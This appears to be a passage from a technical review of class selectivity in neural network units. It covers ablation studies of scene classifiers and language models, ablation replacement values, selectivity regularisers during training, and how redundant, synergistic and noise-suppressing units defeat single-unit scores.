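The largest of 365 drops in class accuracy will look big even if the differences between classes are only noise. Suppose that ablating a unit changes whether the network is right on 10 per cent of images, and that each change is equally likely to fix an error or cause one, whatever the class. With 200 validation images per class, the number Zhou and colleagues give, the change in a class's accuracy would have a standard deviation of √(0.1/200), or 2.2 percentage points. On average, the worst of the 365 classes would then lose between 6 and 7 points, even though the unit is not specialised for any class.

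The number of images may have been smaller. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, gives 100 validation images per class for this dataset. With that number, the worst class would lose about 9 points by chance, so the 10-point mark that more than half of the conv5 units passed is not very demanding if ablation changes that many answers.

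However, chance can't plausibly explain the largest losses. Even with only 100 images per class, random changes would typically produce a 23-point loss in the worst class only if the ablation changed the outcome on more than 60 per cent of images. Random changes also would not favour related classes, whereas ablating the waterfall unit reduced accuracy on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs.

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues also mixed a layer's units into an equal number of random combinations, removed one combination at a time and again noted the largest loss for any class. Removing a single unit generally hurt the worst-hit class more than removing a random combination did. Picking the worst-hit class inflates both sets of losses, so the gap between them is better evidence of specialisation than their size.

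Bau and colleagues also ranked units on one set of images and tested them on another. They ranked the 512 units in a late layer of VGG-16 by how much ablating each one hurt a class on the training images, then measured the damage on held-out images. In a balanced test where guessing gives 50 per cent, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from everything else fell from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent without the top four units, and to 53.5 per cent without the top 20. Across all 365 classes, removing each class's top 20 units lowered accuracy on such tests to an average of 53.0 per cent, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by just 3.6 points. The dependence of classes on small groups of units is therefore not an artifact of selecting and testing units on the same images.

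### Why both results hold

When every class has the same number of test images, the overall loss of accuracy is the average of the losses for the individual classes:

overall loss = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K) / K

Here K is the number of classes and d_k is the accuracy loss for class k. The bed unit's effects on youth hostels and bedrooms add up to 38 points, but averaged over 365 classes they contribute only 0.10 points to the overall loss. Even if removing a unit reduced one class from perfect accuracy to zero without affecting the others, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.27 points. In ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it would fall by 0.1 points.

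Two invented units in a network with 365 classes show how the measures can reverse a ranking.

| Unit | Loss for its worst class | Loss for every other class | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 20 points | 0 | 0.05 points |
| Unselective | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

The selective unit matters 40 times as much by the worst class, and the unselective one about nine times as much overall.

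Ablation to zero strengthens this pattern. A ReLU unit with a selectivity index of 1 outputs zero for all classes but one, so setting it to zero changes nothing for the others. Removing a unit that is active on every image can affect every answer. Removing unselective units can therefore affect more of the images that count toward the overall measure, however the later layers use those units. The cap on the drop in accuracy does not apply exactly to the test loss that Morcos and colleagues used, because the loss on a single class can rise without limit. But the test loss still averages over images the selective unit cannot affect.

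The first study supports the claim that selectivity doesn't identify the units whose removal most hurts performance across all classes, which is the performance that matters to an engineer who wants a smaller general-purpose network. It doesn't show that the network can recognize bedrooms without its bed unit. The second study supports the claim that a more selective unit is likely to matter more to some class, which is relevant to unlearning. But that class may not be the one the unit responds to most strongly, and the study doesn't show that unselective units can be removed without harm.

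How strongly a class depends on single units also varies with how the network is trained. Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet with dropout in conv5, which randomly silences units in that layer during training. Removing a conv5 unit then caused a much smaller loss of accuracy on the class it affected most, but removing a unit from the layer before caused a larger one. The retrained network was also 2 points less accurate.

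Both studies are now old, and the image classifiers they tested were already a few years old at the time. The tasks had fixed lists of classes. Later work still uses the two studies as reference points. For example, *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) contrasts the first study, which used selectivity as a stand-in for importance, with the second, which used the accuracy lost per class.

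### What to put in place of an activation

The measured importance of a unit also depends on the value that replaces its activation. Zero removes the unit's contribution to the next layer's sums, but nothing makes it a neutral state for the unit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which tests groups of components in language models, therefore calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model".

Of the invented units in the comparison of scores, unit U is nearly always off, so an output of zero is normal for it. Unit V has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on non-class inputs, so zero is eight standard deviations below that mean. Setting V to zero would give later layers a value that never occurred in training. If ablating V does more damage than ablating U, some of the extra damage may come from this unusual input rather than from the lost information.

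This complicates any comparison with the selectivity index, which is high for quiet units such as U and low for constantly active ones such as V. Zero ablation changes quiet units only slightly but constantly active ones drastically, which could by itself produce a negative correlation between selectivity and damage. It is uncertain how much this contributed to the correlation of −0.428 for CIFAR-10. The comparison that led Morcos and colleagues to prefer zeros to averages used networks of that kind, so zero was probably not especially disruptive there.

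Work on language models more often replaces a unit's activations with their average, or with activations from another input (resample ablation). *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues that both methods keep a model closer to its usual activations. They also remove only information that varies between the inputs. If every test prompt is an English question, an average over those prompts still conveys that the text is English. Setting activations to zero removes that information too, so the two kinds of ablation measure the effects of removing different information.

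Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's activation can do harm. The replacement can delete information about the input, or it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. They propose using the constant that does the least damage. Any constant deletes all information about the input, so if another constant does more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

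The test used GPT-2, an early language model, and prompts in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives an apple to someone. The model should continue with "John". The components tested were attention heads, which move information between words, and whole blocks of neurons. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did only 11.1 per cent as much damage as replacing it with zero, and 33.0 per cent as much as replacing it with its average. Most of the damage measured by zero ablation therefore came from spoofing.

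The choice of replacement value also changed how the components ranked. Li and Janson compared each ranking with one from a more careful method, which takes the replacement activation from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for averages and 0.907 for the best constant. These results concern large components in one task, and single neurons may behave differently.

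Replacing neurons' activations with averages can harm a model more than setting them to zero. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) removed 30 per cent of the neurons in a late layer of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Setting the neurons to zero raised perplexity from 7.0 to between 11.6 and 12.8, while replacing their activations with averages raised it to between about 14.4 and 15.8.

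One possible explanation is that activations can be unusual in combination even when each value is normal on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple case in which a class's activations on two neurons fill a disc of radius r. If one input lies at the disc's right edge and another at its top edge, combining the first neuron's activation from the right-edge input with the second neuron's activation from the top-edge input gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc.

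Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods shift activations away from natural ones, but they don't consider every shift harmful. A shift doesn't affect later computation if the following weights cancel it, and the glare unit in the invented ski-resort classifier is an extreme case of this. A shift is misleading if it activates a path through the network that natural inputs leave unused. A drop in accuracy then shows something about the altered network that may not be true of the original.

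### Which activations carry the effect

Many methods describe a unit by the few inputs that activate it most. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) asked how much of the effect of removing a unit falls on those inputs. They set each feature map of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded the changes in accuracy and loss for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They then sorted the images by the unit's activation and calculated what share of the total change, ignoring its direction, came from the most activating images.

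| Share of images, highest activations first | Share of the effect, all layers | Share of the effect, last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per cent (100 images) | 1.5 per cent | 2.0 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 10.2 per cent | 13.6 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 31.4 per cent | 39.4 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 77.5 per cent | 84.6 per cent |

An image among the top 100 has about eight times the average effect, and about ten times in the last group of layers. But these images are so few that almost all of the effect comes from the others. In the first layer, the effect is spread nearly evenly, and the top tenth of images accounts for 12.4 per cent of it.

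The method probably makes the effect look somewhat more spread out than it is. It adds up absolute changes, so thousands of tiny shifts in loss can outweigh a few changed predictions. If a unit is rarely at zero, zero ablation also disturbs images on which its activation was typical. Still, the finding is a problem for scores based on a short list of top images. One ResNet-50 unit responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds to dog-like animals. Deleting it as a snow unit could also affect how the network classifies dogs.

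Haider and colleagues tested whether part of a neuron's activation range can be removed without removing the rest. They used language models that sort texts into categories, such as news about sport or business, and ranked the neurons in a late layer by their activations for one category. In GPT-2, setting the top half of the neurons to zero lowered accuracy on the chosen news category by 87 points and on the others by 16. They then zeroed each of these neurons only when its activation was within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for that category. Accuracy on the chosen category still fell by 85 points, but accuracy on the others fell by only 6.

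The separation was much less clean in Llama-3.2-3B. Zeroing whole neurons caused a drop of 93 points for the chosen news category and 66 for the others, and restricting the range reduced the drop for the others only to 48. The interventions also changed many neurons, so some of the damage to other categories may have come from general disruption to the model. At least in GPT-2, though, neurons with high scores for one category also contributed to others at different activation levels.

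### Removing units chosen by their activations

The strongest effects in the scene classifiers came from units that researchers chose by ablation. Tests of units chosen by activation alone have given more mixed results.

Bau and colleagues studied a network that generates pictures of churches, ranking the units in one layer by how well their active areas overlapped with the trees in the finished pictures. Removing the top 20 units reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3 per cent and left buildings and other objects intact. In places, the network filled in walls and windows that the trees had hidden. But such a score may work better in a generator than in other networks, because a unit's activation at one position helps to produce the corresponding part of the picture.

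The audio study *What Do Neurons Listen To?* also ablated the neurons it had selected by their activations. Zeroing 22 neurons specific to both angry and happy speech made the model worse at recognizing those two emotions, with only minor changes for the others. Zeroing random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. For music, zeroing 26 neurons specific to both classical music and jazz instead improved the recognition of country and pop, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The selected neurons influenced the classifier, but their scores could not be used to predict which genres would change or in which direction.

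*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) gives each neuron in a language model an impact score for every input, then compares the neuron's average score on questions from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with its average on random text. Switching off the 28 neurons with the largest differences, about 0.006 per cent of the total, reduced performance by 17.8 per cent. Switching off 28 neurons with a high average impact, or 28 random ones, did almost nothing. This favours contrasting a target with other inputs over looking for neurons that are always strongly engaged, though it is less direct evidence for scores that contrast activations rather than impact. The random neurons came one from each layer, so the comparison doesn't rule out that the selected ones were in more sensitive layers.

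### Selective neurons in larger models

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, June 2026) extended the question to language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. Dravid and colleagues divided neurons into two groups by whether they recur in other models. They run two models on the same data and count a pair of neurons, one from each model, as a match if each is the other's closest counterpart by activation correlation. They call the matched neurons Rosetta Neurons.

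The number of Rosetta Neurons grows with model size, but more slowly than the total number of neurons. A model with ten times as many neurons has roughly three to five times as many Rosetta Neurons. Rosetta Neurons also become more selective in larger models, while the rest stay unselective or become less selective. An average over all neurons would hide this difference.

Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity in three ways, none of which was the class index. For language models, they measured whether a neuron's outgoing weights favour a small set of words. For vision models, they asked GPT-5.4 whether the 20 images that activated a neuron most had one visual feature in common. A third measure, based on how often a neuron's input sum takes extreme values, showed the same split in both kinds of model. They describe all three measures as proxies.

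One Rosetta Neuron in the language model Pythia-6.9B is highly selective for JavaScript. When Dravid and colleagues used its average activation to pick JavaScript out of code in six programming languages, the selection had an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. Another neuron in the same layer, whose top activations also came from JavaScript, scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for random selection. The first neuron is a far better detector than the hidden units Gale and colleagues examined in AlexNet, although it only had to distinguish JavaScript from five other languages. Its F1 score measures how well it detects JavaScript, not whether the model needs the neuron.

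Dravid and colleagues offer a mathematical model of why selective neurons might be important. It assumes that a network has more features to represent than neurons, and that it benefits from giving the most useful ones clean neurons of their own:

maximise Σ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

Here wᵣ is the importance of the feature with rank r, and sᵣ measures how cleanly a single neuron isolates it. N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making an already clean neuron cleaner brings less and less benefit. If importance falls with rank as r^(−β), where β is greater than 1, the best allocation is

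sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1

up to a cutoff rank r₀, and zero beyond it. With β = 2 and a cutoff of 100, the feature ranked 10th gets an isolation of 99, the 50th gets 3, and those beyond the 100th get none. Quadrupling the number of neurons roughly doubles the cutoff to 200. More features then have clean neurons, but they make up a smaller share of the total, and the isolation of the 10th feature rises to 399.

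The model fits the observed growth and implies that the most selective neurons carry the most valuable features, contrary to the 2018 suggestion that selective units might be harmful. But the model assumes that networks allocate neurons by importance, so it isn't evidence that they do.

The causal test used Pythia-160M, a much smaller model with 36,864 neurons of the relevant kind. Dravid and colleagues set its 2,672 Rosetta Neurons, about 7 per cent of the total, to zero and measured perplexity on a broad collection of text. For comparison, they made five random draws of the same number of other neurons, spread across layers in the same way, and zeroed each set. Zeroing the Rosetta Neurons raised perplexity much more.

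Matching the layers makes this comparison fairer than pooling them would. The damage was also to general performance, where the older studies had found that selective units mattered no more than others. But Dravid and colleagues chose the neurons because they recur in another model, not because they are selective. Recurring neurons may matter because they represent features that any language model needs, whether or not each neuron responds to only one thing. Pythia-160M is also near the bottom of the size range, where the two groups differ least in selectivity. Isolating the role of selectivity would require comparing more and less selective neurons within the recurring group, preferably in a larger model.

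## Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablating a unit shows how well a trained network performs without it, but not whether the network could have learned the task equally well without ever developing such a unit. To find out whether networks need selective units, researchers have to change selectivity during training and compare the resulting networks.

In principle, a network can identify classes without highly selective units. Suppose each of four units outputs 1 for five of ten classes and 0 for the other five, and no two classes produce the same pattern. The four activations together identify the class. Yet each unit averages 1 on its preferred class and 4/9 on the others, so its selectivity index is only 0.38. Ten units that each responded to a single class would have an index of 1. Only experiments can show whether training produces such codes and how accurately they classify.

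### Adding selectivity to the loss

Leavitt and Morcos controlled selectivity through the loss. Training repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, so the loss can only include quantities that change smoothly with the weights. The selectivity index is suitable because it is a ratio of average activations. Precision among the top images is not, because it jumps whenever an image from one class displaces an image from another. Their loss is

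loss = −Σ y_c log(ŷ_c) − αμ

The first term is the usual classification loss, summed over classes c. Here y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the probability the network assigns to class c. The second term is the selectivity regulariser. (A regulariser is an addition to the loss that steers training towards networks with some property.) It contains the mean selectivity

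μ = (1/L) Σ_l (1/U_l) Σ_u SI_u

where SI_u is the selectivity index of unit u, U_l is the number of units in layer l, and L is the number of layers. Averaging within each layer first prevents the deeper layers, which have more units, from dominating. The output layer is left out because its units have to be class-selective.

The loss penalizes selectivity when the weight α is negative and rewards it when α is positive, and a larger magnitude strengthens the effect. With α = −1, for example, lowering the mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the loss by 0.13. The loss would still fall slightly overall if the probability of the correct class dropped from 0.60 to 0.53, because that raises the first term by 0.12.

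Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks for each setting, each from different random starting weights. During training, they computed the index on each batch of images, with about 20 to 25 images per class. They measured the finished networks on the whole test set.

### Accuracy with less and more selectivity

They used ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, and two other convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

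| Network | Mean selectivity without regulariser | Mean selectivity with regulariser | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet-18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet-20 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet-20 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 points |
| VGG-16 | 0.35 | 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG-16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 point |

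ResNet-18 was most accurate at α = −1, where its accuracy rose from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. Its accuracy dropped only when mean selectivity fell below about 0.10. ResNet-20 could lose 60 per cent of its selectivity without losing accuracy, and lost only about 2 points of accuracy when nearly all of its selectivity was removed.

The gain for ResNet-18 doesn't necessarily mean that selective units were harming accuracy. Many regularisers improve accuracy on new images by stopping a network from fitting its training images too closely, and Tiny ImageNet has only 500 training images per class. The penalty may have helped partly in this way, and a penalty on something other than selectivity might have helped too. The small drops in accuracy in the other networks are better evidence on whether selectivity is necessary, because a general benefit from regularisation would not explain how a network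 can stay nearly as accurate with so little selectivity.

Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy. In ResNet-18 and VGG-16, even the smallest α tested, 0.1, had a significant effect. At α = 5, ResNet-18 classified only about 25 per cent of images correctly.

Leavitt and Morcos checked two other explanations for these losses. In ResNet-20, the reward left some units permanently silent. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every training image gets no signal to change, so it never recovers. When they switched to a variant of ReLU that lets part of a negative sum through, no units were silent, but accuracy still collapsed. The reward might also have produced units that respond to very few images, since such units can easily have a high index. But ResNet-20 had already lost 5 points of accuracy at α = 0.7, when most of its units still responded to over 80 per cent of images.

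The effect also depended on the layer. Penalising selectivity in only the first three layers improved ResNet-18 and made little difference to ResNet-20. The same penalty in the last three layers improved ResNet-18 by less than half a point at best and made ResNet-20 worse. Selectivity therefore seems more useful near the output than near the input.

### Whether selectivity moved to combinations of units

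A network could satisfy the regulariser without losing selectivity. Suppose unit a responds only to cats and unit b only to dogs, both with an activation of 1. The network could replace them with two mixed units, u = 0.6a + 0.4b and v = 0.4a + 0.6b. If cats and dogs are the only classes, each unit's index drops from 1 to 0.2, but the next layer can still recover the cat signal exactly, because 3u − 2v = a.

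To test for such mixing, Leavitt and Morcos used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two sets of activations by finding the combinations of units that correlate most strongly. The distance between two layers is zero if one is a reversible linear mix of the other. Networks with different random starting weights always differ somewhat, so they used the distances between pairs of low-selectivity networks as a baseline. Low-selectivity networks were further from ordinary networks than from one another, except in ResNet-18 at the weakest penalty. The regulariser had therefore done more than remix the units. However, the test doesn't show what else had changed, or whether combinations of units were still selective.

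In a second test, Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the regulariser had suppressed selectivity or only hidden it in combinations of units. For each layer, they searched for the rotation of the activations that gave the highest mean selectivity, then measured that selectivity on separate images. The search recovered less selectivity when the penalty was stronger, which supports their view that the regulariser suppressed it. However, in the last two convolutional layers, the search recovered about the same amount whatever the penalty. The result is also an average over as many directions as there are units, so a few highly selective combinations could remain.

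A network could also lower the index by adding a constant to every activation, as with the invented unit V. This can't be the whole explanation, because the penalty also reduced the units' precision, which adding a constant doesn't change.

### Selective units early in training

It is unclear why networks develop selectivity if they can manage with so little of it. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity during the training of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They divided the network into four groups of layers and computed every unit's selectivity index after each epoch (one pass through the training images).

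Selectivity rose sharply in all four groups during the first epoch, mostly within the first fifth of it. It fell quickly over the next few epochs in the first three groups and settled at a lower level, but it stayed high in the last group. Ranadive and colleagues therefore describe the selective units in the earlier layers of a finished network as a vestige of early training.

They also removed units at different stages of training, starting with the most selective. In the first and third groups, this did the most damage in the early epochs, relative to the network's accuracy at the time. The pattern was less clear in the second group. Removing units in random order did about the same damage throughout training.

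But in all three groups, removing random units hurt more than removing selective ones throughout training, even in the early epochs. Selective units thus mattered more early in training than later, but even then they mattered less than the average unit. Zero ablation may understate their importance because it barely changes units whose activations are already near zero. Removing selective units hurt more than removing random ones only in the last group, where it did so throughout training.

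Ranadive and colleagues then penalised selectivity in the first three groups with a strong regulariser, α = −20. When they applied it from the start, accuracy fell well below normal and had not recovered after 60 epochs. When they waited at least one epoch, the network did almost as well as without the penalty. Increasing selectivity in the early epochs also lowered accuracy.

They conclude that early selectivity is critical to successful training, but other evidence weakens this claim. Networks penalised for only the first four epochs caught up by epoch 20, although these networks may have gone through a selective phase after the penalty ended. A penalty this strong could also disrupt training in other ways. With α = −20, a mean selectivity of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, almost as much as the 6.9 from guessing among 1,000 classes. At α = −1, the setting that worked best for ResNet-18 on Tiny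 ImageNet, the penalty made little difference regardless of when it began.

It is still uncertain why selectivity appears so early. Ranadive and colleagues found that early and late layers represent images in similar ways during the first epochs, which suggests that the network is then close to a single linear step. They speculate that later layers initially pass along class signals from earlier ones, a crude shortcut that the network stops using as training continues.

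### Being able to do without selective units

In a position paper, Leavitt and Morcos write that studying class selectivity in single neurons may be "a red herring" for understanding networks. This claim goes further than their experiments, because a network trained with a penalty on selectivity can find a solution that uses few selective units even if an ordinary network depends on the ones it has. The comparison of activations suggests that the two kinds of network work differently, since the activations in one's layers are not just recombinations of those in the other's.

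Ablation can test whether an ordinary network uses its selective units, and it often finds evidence that it does, as with the scene classifier's bed unit. The regulariser experiments measured accuracy over all classes, so they could miss changes in how the network recognizes particular classes.

The position paper proposes a better test for trained networks. If a network relies on single neurons that respond to curves, removing them should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If it relies more on combinations of neurons, removing the activity along a curve-selective combination should do more damage than removing single neurons. The scene-classifier experiments did only part of this test, because they compared single units with random combinations, which may not represent anything.

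In the training experiments, ResNet-18 was about as accurate with a mean selectivity of 0.12 as with 0.35. A layer with a low selectivity index can therefore still carry information about the classes, and a network with no clear class detectors can still classify well.

Robustness matters as well as accuracy on ordinary test images. Ranadive and colleagues describe follow-up work by Leavitt and Morcos in which less selectivity made networks more robust to natural changes in images, while more selectivity made them more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small alterations designed to cause errors.

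### Transformers and language models

Later studies of transformers have penalised related properties, but not class selectivity itself. Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, tried to suppress monosemantic neurons, meaning neurons that respond to only one feature. They score a neuron's activation z on an input by how unusual it is:

score = (z − z̄)² / S²

Here z̄ is the neuron's average activation and S² is its variance. The score can be computed without labels, but it measures how rare and extreme an activation is, not whether the neuron responds to only one kind of input. A neuron that outputs 1 on 1 per cent of inputs and 0 on the rest scores 99 whenever it is active, whether the inputs that activate it are all French text or half French text and half chess problems.

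Replacing a selective neuron's activation with its average during training can backfire. Suppose a neuron outputs 7 for cats, its average is 1, and later layers receive the 1. Training then adjusts the network to raise this value, which may also raise the neuron's own output from 7 to 8. Wang and colleagues reverse the sign of the adjustment, so the output falls to 6.

They applied this while fine-tuning existing models, or training them further for a particular task. BERT, an early language model, improved from 79.6 to 80.2 on a collection of language tests, and image transformers gained at most 0.2 points. They suppressed only the highest-scoring neuron in each batch, so the results are weak evidence about what happens when a network has few selective neurons.

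Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, came closer to the original experiment by training language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch. They added a penalty on the highest-scoring 2 per cent of neurons in two middle layers. With no example questions in the prompt, average accuracy on three question-answering tests rose by only about 1 point, and dropout did equally well for the middle-sized model. On one of the tests, a set of mostly four-option science questions, every model scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The models received only a tenth of the usual training.

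Yan, Xiang and colleagues argue for the opposite approach in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024). They added a regulariser to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The regulariser pushes the activations for different inputs to be less alike. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of answers that GPT-3.5 judged acceptable rose from 44 to 56 per cent for the base version of Llama-2-7B, but only from 56 to 57 per cent for Llama-3-8B.

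Yan and colleagues treat this dissimilarity as a proxy for monosemanticity. But they measure dissimilarity by the angle between two inputs' activations, which stays the same if the activations are rotated so that each neuron mixes several features. Their results therefore support more varied activations, but not necessarily more selective neurons.

The two groups also disagree about model size. Wang and colleagues believe that large models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. In random samples of 1,000 neurons per model, they found that neurons were less selective for any one feature as models grew from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Yan and colleagues used a measure based on neurons' weights and found no consistent relationship between monosemanticity and model size.

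Dravid and colleagues found a split between neurons that recur across models and the rest. This split could explain the decline in the random samples, because the recurring neurons are selective and make up a shrinking share of the total. Recurring neurons arise from training, since untrained networks have few matching neurons and show no clear trend with size. In larger models, recurring neurons respond more often to specialised text such as code and mathematics, even though models of all sizes were trained on the same mixture and amount of text.

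## Units that duplicate each other or work only together

A network can classify well with few selective units because its later layers combine the activations of many units. Activation-based scores rate each unit separately, ignoring the rest of its layer. Three invented pairs of units show what such scores miss. For each pair, half of the inputs belong to the class, so always giving the same answer would be right 50 per cent of the time. A readout (the later computation that turns the two activations into an answer) classifies every input correctly. Ablation here means setting a unit's activation to zero.

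### Duplicate units

Units A and B both output 1 for class inputs and 0 for all others. The readout adds the two activations and outputs "class" if the sum is above 0.5. Both units have a selectivity index of 1 and a ROC area of 1. Ablating either one alone does not change accuracy, because the sum is still 1 for class inputs. Ablating both reduces accuracy to 50 per cent.

This result depends on the readout. With a threshold of 1.5, ablating either unit would make the network miss every class input, even though the other unit still identifies the class perfectly. Doubling the remaining unit's outgoing weight would restore full accuracy.

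Two units with equal scores can also complement each other. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, compare pairs of variables that look identical when examined singly but differ in how much they add to each other. Suppose each of two units has a mean of 1 on class inputs and −1 on the others, with a standard deviation of 1, so that each has a d′ of 2. The means of their sum differ by 4, and its standard deviation depends on ρ, the correlation between the two units' variation within a class:

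d′ of the sum = 4 / √(2 + 2ρ)

| ρ | d′ of each unit | d′ of the sum | Accuracy with one unit | Accuracy with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 84 per cent | 84 per cent |
| 0 | 2 | 2.8 | 84 per cent | 92 per cent |
| −0.9 | 2 | 8.9 | 84 per cent | Over 99.99 per cent |

Only the pair with ρ = 1 is redundant. When ρ is 0, adding the units averages out some of their noise, and when ρ is negative, much of the noise cancels. The single-unit scores are the same in all three rows.

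Checking whether two units' activations are correlated does not solve the problem. With ρ = 0, the activations still have a correlation of 0.5 over all inputs, because both units are more active for the class. Deleting one as a near-duplicate would raise the error rate from 8 to 16 per cent.

### Units that are informative only together

Units C and D are each either on or off, and the four combinations are equally common. An input belongs to the class if exactly one of the two units is on, a rule called exclusive-or.

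| Unit C | Unit D | Class input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | No |

Each unit is on for half of the class inputs and half of the others. The difference between its average activations on the two groups is therefore 0, its ROC area is 0.5 and its mutual information with the label is 0 bits. Together, the two units provide 1 bit of information about the label, which removes all uncertainty about it.

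Two ReLU units in the next layer are enough to use this information, because ReLU(C − D) + ReLU(D − C) equals 1 for class inputs and 0 for the rest. If C is set to zero, the sum becomes D, which matches the label only half the time. Ablating either C or D therefore lowers accuracy by 50 points, even though both have the lowest possible scores.

Guyon and Elisseeff use a noisy version of this example to warn against discarding low-scoring variables before training a classifier. A single weighted sum with one threshold can get at most three of the four exclusive-or combinations right, or 75 per cent of inputs, so in a network with only two classes, the last layer before the output can't make full use of such a pair. Earlier layers don't have this restriction. Amjad and colleagues suspected synergy in the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network, where ablating units in order of their scores did about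 as much damage as ablating them at random. The units there had varied activations but individually carried little information about the class. This fits synergy, but Amjad and colleagues did not measure it directly.

### Units that cancel noise

A unit can also be uninformative by itself and useful to a plain weighted sum. Let s be 1 for class inputs and 0 for the others, and let n be noise that is 0 or 1 equally often, whatever the class. Unit E outputs s + n, and unit F outputs only n. The readout subtracts them:

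E − F = (s + n) − n = s

Unit F averages 0.5 on both groups of inputs, so it scores at chance level on every single-unit measure. But without it, the readout receives s + n, and half of the non-class inputs cross a threshold of 0.5, which lowers accuracy to 75 per cent. Moving the threshold would not help, because unit E outputs 1 equally often for class and non-class inputs.

Statisticians call a variable like F a suppressor. *cc-Shapley* (2026) connects suppressors with collider bias, in which two unrelated causes become informative about each other once their common effect is known. Here the class and the noise are the causes, and unit E is their common effect. F alone gives no information about the class, but when E is 1, the input belongs to the class if F is 0 and does not if F is 1.

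Real noise rarely cancels so neatly. Suppose the class changes only E's mean, and the noise in E and F has standard deviations σ_E and σ_F and correlation c. For normally distributed noise, the best linear prediction of E's noise is F's noise multiplied by c σ_E/σ_F. Subtracting this prediction removes as much noise as F allows, so the best weights satisfy

w_F / w_E = −c σ_E / σ_F

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the same ratio from the optimal classifier. F's weight is zero only if its noise is uncorrelated with E's. If c is 0.9 and E's noise has three times the standard deviation of F's, F's weight is 2.7 times as large as E's and has the opposite sign.

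### Readout weights and activation patterns

Brain researchers met this problem when they trained classifiers on recordings from many sensors and took large weights as signs of relevant brain activity. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two channels, only one of which differs between the conditions. That channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label. The best linear combination of the two reaches 0.92, and it gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. If both conditions are equally common, adding the second channel reduces errors from about 7 to 1 per cent.

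Haufe and colleagues distinguish a readout's weights from its activation pattern. The weights specify how to combine the channels to recover a signal. The activation pattern describes how strongly the recovered signal appears in each channel. For a readout z, a weighted sum of the channels x_j, the pattern is

a_j = Cov(x_j, z) / Var(z)

In the invented pair, E has weight 1 and F has weight −1, so the readout equals s. The covariance of s with E is Var(s), and its covariance with F is 0. The activation pattern is therefore 1 for E and 0 for F.

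The difference between a unit's averages is closely related to this pattern. If p is the share of inputs that belong to the class and y is 1 for class inputs and 0 for others, then

Cov(x_j, y) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

Haufe and colleagues note that if ordinary least squares produced the weights, replacing z with the label changes only the pattern's scale. Ranking units by the difference between their class averages therefore ranks them by an activation pattern, whereas the damage from ablation depends on the weights.

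Haufe and colleagues tested whether the problem arises beyond two channels by simulating 100 datasets with 64 channels, a weak signal and a stronger distractor. The classifiers' weights correlated with the true signal pattern at only 0.44 to 0.76, and they were consistently large in an area that contained the distractor but no signal. The recovered activation patterns correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99, as did the covariance of each channel with the label.

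Haufe and colleagues consider the weights misleading and recommend interpreting the activation pattern instead. This makes sense in brain imaging, where the readout is the researcher's own tool. A channel that records only the heartbeat may help remove noise from another channel, but the mental process under study doesn't depend on it. In an artificial network, the readout is part of the system, so removing a noise-cancelling unit makes the network perform worse. To find out which units a network depends on, a researcher has to consider the weights, because the activation pattern is misleading for this purpose.

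### Suppressors in explanation methods

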